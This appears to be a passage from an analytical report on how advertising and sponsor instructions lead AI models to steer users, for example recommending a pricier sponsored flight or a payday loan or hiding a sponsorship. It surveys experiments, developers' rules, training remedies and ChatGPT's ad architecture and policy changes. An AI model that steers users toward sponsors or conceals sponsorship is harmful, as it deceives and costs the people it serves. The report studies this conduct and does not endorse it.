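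The title of *Just Ask for a Table* overstates the table's role. The sentence that worked best asked for a table but also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and the sponsored flight was always the more expensive one. In the open models, the same rule worked nearly as well without a table. Maier and colleagues did not test a request for a table alone, so their results don't show how much the table adds.

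The difference matters when price isn't the buyer's main concern. "Pick the cheapest" works for two similar flights, but it could leave someone with a health insurance policy that excludes the treatment they need. That person could still ask for a table and judge the differences themselves, though the study did not test that last step.

Users also need a reason to ask for a comparison. In the bookshop experiment, fewer than a quarter of the shoppers whom the assistant tried to persuade reported any bias. Maier and colleagues propose teaching the technique in schools, which would cost far less than retraining every commercial assistant. This would help people who suspect nothing only if they learned to ask for comparisons out of habit.

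Even a neutral comparison fails if the assistant never received the better option. If the travel site's search drops the $420 flight, the assistant can make a neutral table of the remaining flights and put the $480 flight at the top. The customer would have to check another site to find the cheaper one. Maier and colleagues expect price-comparison services to limit how much extra a sponsor can charge, as Skyscanner and Kayak did for airfares. But comparison sites can have the same conflict. One of them, LendEDU, sold places in its rankings.

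Maier and colleagues argue that neither remedy helps someone who needs money today and gets a recommendation for a payday loan, which leaves safety training as the only control. They did not try the four sentences in their payday-loan test, so this argument is untested. They also overlook the deployer, which could refuse payday lenders as sponsors.

### One more line in the system prompt

A deployer that wants its assistant to put customers first can say so in the system prompt. Wu and colleagues tested this on nine models by adding one of three instructions after the request to prioritise sponsors: act only in the customer's best interests, act only in the booking website's, or consider both equally.

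Most of the models shifted in the expected direction, recommending the sponsored flight least often under the customer line and most often under the website line. Many models' rates stayed well short of either extreme. DeepSeek-R1's rate ranged from 3% to 50% for one income group and from 51% to 99% for the other. The paper reports the higher range for the less well-off users, the reverse of its main result for that model, so the labels may be swapped.

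Sponsored recommendations from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini rose sharply in all but one case, often to more than 90%, even when the line told the models to serve only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning recommended the sponsor much less often, even when the line told it to serve only the website. Wu and colleagues report both results but don't explain them.

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-4o. The rate fell from 45% to 26% with the customer line and to 35% with the equal line, and stayed about the same (47%) with the website line. They conclude that a user with thirty tokens outperforms a site operator with "a full system-prompt rewrite". That comparison is unfair to operators, because the user's sentence named the exact rule for choosing, whereas the customer line stated a general aim and competed with a request to favour sponsors. A deployer could write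 the same rule into its prompt or delete the request.

Ordinary software could also print every matching fare in price order above the assistant's reply, so that the model doesn't decide which fares the customer sees. Even a customer who suspects nothing would then see the $420 flight. Neither team tested this, and it would fail if the site left fares out of the list, but it doesn't depend on how a particular model interprets a sentence about best interests.

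All of these remedies require a deployer that wants to give up the extra income. Wu and colleagues argue that websites should share responsibility with developers for their assistants' behaviour, because instructions can make most models favour users more. A deployer also has to measure recommendations again after every change to the prompt, because a line meant to protect customers can backfire, as it did with GPT-5.1.

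### What developers' rules say about deployers

Developers decide how far a model should go along with a deployer that works against its users. OpenAI gives its answer in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. It published the current version on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Spec's five core values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls the first "the foundation of this approach".

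The document also ranks instructions. OpenAI sets the outer limits, deployers (which it calls "developers") direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within the deployer's limits. In the flight case, this ranking favours the travel company's instruction to promote its partner, but the values of honesty and human agency favour the customer, since OpenAI describes agency as strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

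A rule against misleading customers protects them from a deployer only if the deployer can't switch it off. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, separates hard rules that neither deployers nor users can override from a larger set of defaults. In the same document, OpenAI promises not to use its own system messages to compromise a model's objectivity, but this promise covers only its own products, such as ChatGPT. It doesn't cover an assistant that a travel company builds on an OpenAI model.

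In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complained mainly that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. Steering is often a difficult case. For example, a travel company may legitimately promote a partner, the $480 flight is a good flight, and the customer loses only $60.

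Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as published in January 2026, lets deployers restrict and adjust what Claude does for users but not turn it against the users' interests. This clearly allows a shop to limit Claude to its own shoes and forbids a lender from having it deceive people about fees. The distinction is less helpful for the two Denver flights, because someone still has to decide whether costing the customer $60 counts as working against them.

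Written rules show what a developer intends, but its models may not fully follow them. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

### What training against steering would need

Training can probably make a large difference. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol mostly ignored a firm order to steer. The study can't show which part of the model's training caused this, but it shows that a capable model need not obey such an order.

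A developer would need training examples in which the sponsor's product is sometimes the best choice. If the sponsored flight were always the worse one, a model could learn to avoid sponsors. It would then recommend a $480 flight over a sponsored one at $420, and honest deployers would stop using it. The examples would also need to include legitimate limits, such as a shop that sells only its own shoes, so that the model learns to accept those and refuse illegitimate ones.

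Training a model not to steer needs a reward that depends on what happened to the user. This is easy for flights, because the developer can generate the fares and knows which ticket is better. Disclosure is much harder to score, because judge models differ widely in what they classify as concealment. A model trained on the most lenient judge's scores could learn to write "our partner airline" and disclose nothing more.

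The training would also have to cover many kinds of products and ways of running the model, because GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus each protected users in only some of the tests by Wu and colleagues.

A system card, a developer's report on a new model, would be a good place for the results. To be useful to a deployer, it would need to give the rate of sponsored recommendations with and without a sponsor's instruction, with reasoning on and off, and for harmful products as well as overpriced ones. It would also need to show how often the model disclosed the sponsorship. Wu and colleagues found so much variation that they recommend testing each model before using it with ads.

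Developers have a commercial reason to hesitate before training models to resist steering, because deployers are their customers. A travel company that wants to steer users can choose the model that complies most readily, or download an open-weight model and train the resistance out of it. Training the model also doesn't prevent a search system from hiding the cheaper flight.

### Keeping ads out of the answer

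Another approach is to let the company sell advertising but keep it away from the model that writes the answer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT does this:

1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for ads that match.
2. A language model trained for the task reads the chat and nominates candidates.
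3. Filters check each candidate's relevance and eligibility, apply policy and targeting rules, manage advertisers' budgets and remove duplicates.
4. An auction chooses the ad and sets its price.
5. A last check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late.
6. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below the answer.

The services, models and code that handle ads are separate from those that produce the reply. The ad system receives information about the conversation, but the reply is generated without waiting for the ad system's output. If the separation works as described, the answering model has no list of sponsors to favour. This would remove the mechanism behind most of the steering researchers have measured, since they nearly always told the model who the sponsor was.

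OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published in January, before the first ads ran, promises that answers will be "driven by what's objectively useful, never by advertising". Users can see that the ads are shown separately from the answers, but outsiders can't inspect the systems that produce the answers.

Users can themselves expose the model that writes ChatGPT's answers to an ad's claims. They can ask questions about an ad through the "Ask ChatGPT" feature, and OpenAI's help page says that later chats can refer back to that conversation if the user has turned on the setting for chat history. In the experiment with drug ads, a labelled ad in the model's input swayed the choice of drug, but the experiment can't show whether an ad from a week earlier would still have an effect.

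### How ChatGPT's ad rules changed in 2026

OpenAI has kept its rule about answers since January but has repeatedly changed its rules about where ads may appear and who may buy them. The changelog in its *Ad policies* (2026) records most of these changes.

| Month in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| January | Promised no ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health and politics during the test |
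| April | Stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal or financial advice |
| July | Clarified which health and financial products advertisers may promote, and in which countries |
| August | Permitted ads for legal services in the United States |
| September | Spelled out its right to decline ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position |
| November | Added detail on unsuitable conversations and on the standards for advertisers |

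As of 20 November, OpenAI lets approved American advertisers promote products such as health insurance, medical tests, credit cards, mortgages and personal loans. It bans ads for debt settlement, credit repair and high-risk medical procedures, and still keeps ads out of conversations about someone's sensitive health condition or serious financial hardship. A person comparing mortgage rates could therefore see a lender's ad, but someone who says they can't pay the rent should not.

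This rule is sensible and would keep loan ads away from many of the people in the payday-loan test. But it depends on software recognising hardship when a user mentions it, and under the policy a passing reference may not be enough to exclude a conversation. Automated systems do most of the reviewing, and people handle some of the harder decisions.

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reported in August that OpenAI had updated its February launch post three times without changing the original statement about regulated topics. A reader of that post would have expected stricter limits than the ones in force. The article also reports that ads appeared on 28.69% of the healthcare prompts in an SE Ranking study. Those prompts were commercial queries, so the figure doesn't show that OpenAI broke its rule on personal health conversations.

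The changes are consistent with OpenAI's statement in February that it would expand as its safeguards matured, but they show that the company can relax a limit within months once advertisers want it relaxed. The September clause also allows OpenAI to refuse a competitor's ads, so the ads a user sees may reflect OpenAI's own interests as well as the advertisers' bids.

### Fewer ads or none

A company can weaken the conflict further by showing fewer ads or giving them up.

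| Arrangement | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No advertising | The company's income from advertisers | Its interest in selling its own products |
| A paid plan without ads | Ads for subscribers | Ads for everyone else |
| Holding an ad back when the answer is enough | Ads for things the user no longer needs | The company's power to decide what is enough |

Anthropic's refusal to carry ads is the easiest of these measures to check, because any user can see whether an ad appears. It removes the pressure to please advertisers, though it also gives up ad revenue that could fund free access. But a business that builds its own assistant on Claude can still earn commissions and write a system prompt that favours its sponsors. Wu and colleagues used such a prompt in their tests.

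OpenAI promises to always offer a way to avoid ads in ChatGPT, including a paid plan without them. The paid Go plan, which cost $8 a month in the United States at its January launch, can still carry ads. An ad-free plan removes only the ads, so if the same model serves users with and without ads, any preference it learned in training will also reach subscribers on the ad-free plan.

The third arrangement would train the ad system to show no ad when the assistant has already solved the user's problem. Suppose someone asks how to stop a tap dripping, and the assistant explains how to replace the washer. An ad for a plumber adds little, although an ad for washers might help. A developer could reward the model that nominates ads for proposing nothing instead of the plumber's ad.

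Some evidence suggests that steering can be prevented. In the homework test by Wu and colleagues, three of the ten models didn't recommend a study service when the user didn't need one. The other seven did, so a politely worded condition in the prompt isn't enough for most models.

A system that holds back unhelpful ads would have some to remove from ChatGPT. SE Ranking found that 14.35% of ad impressions were no closer in meaning to the user's prompt than to a randomly chosen one. The figure was 2.6% for pets and 54.2% for news and politics. Similarity in meaning is only a rough guide to whether an ad is useful, but an ad with no connection to the question is unlikely to be useful. Relevant ads that the user doesn't need are harder to deal with because those are the ones that earn money, and a company paid per click loses income each time it holds one back.

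### What separation leaves untouched

A company's ads and its assistant can serve the same goal even if they run on separate code. OpenAI could keep every advertiser's name from the answering model and still train that model to produce conversations in which ads sell well. Its January principles rule out part of this by stating that the company does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue. The first promise is fairly specific, but the second leaves OpenAI to judge what serves users.

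OpenAI is already changing the advertising around ChatGPT's answers. In January, it planned to start with ads at the bottom of answers. By October it was offering a more visual format, which OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) illustrates with grocery ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. Advertisers can also install tools that report what people do on their websites after seeing an ad. Such tools are common in online advertising, but OpenAI also learns from them which kinds of conversation lead to sales.

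The more OpenAI needs ad revenue, the more strongly this affects the product. OpenAI describes advertising as one pillar of its business, alongside subscriptions, sales to companies and fees for using its models. A company with several sources of income can refuse a profitable change more easily than one that depends on ads. But the ads had reached 89 countries by October, and each new market gives OpenAI more revenue to protect.

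The hardest effect to detect would be a general drift towards suggesting purchases. Suppose a user asks how to speed up a five-year-old laptop. One answer explains how to remove unused programs, and another suggests it may be time for a new machine. Both are defensible, but the second turns the conversation towards a purchase and makes a laptop ad more relevant. Rewarding a model for ad revenue per conversation would favour the second answer, even if the company never named a brand.

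A paired test that swapped one laptop maker for another would not detect a drift towards suggesting purchases, because the drift favours no particular sponsor. Comparing ChatGPT's free and ad-free plans would not detect it either if both used the same model. An auditor would have to put the same questions to versions of the model from before and after advertising began, and count how often each suggested buying something. Only OpenAI is certain to have the older versions, and the auditor would still have to account for other changes between versions.
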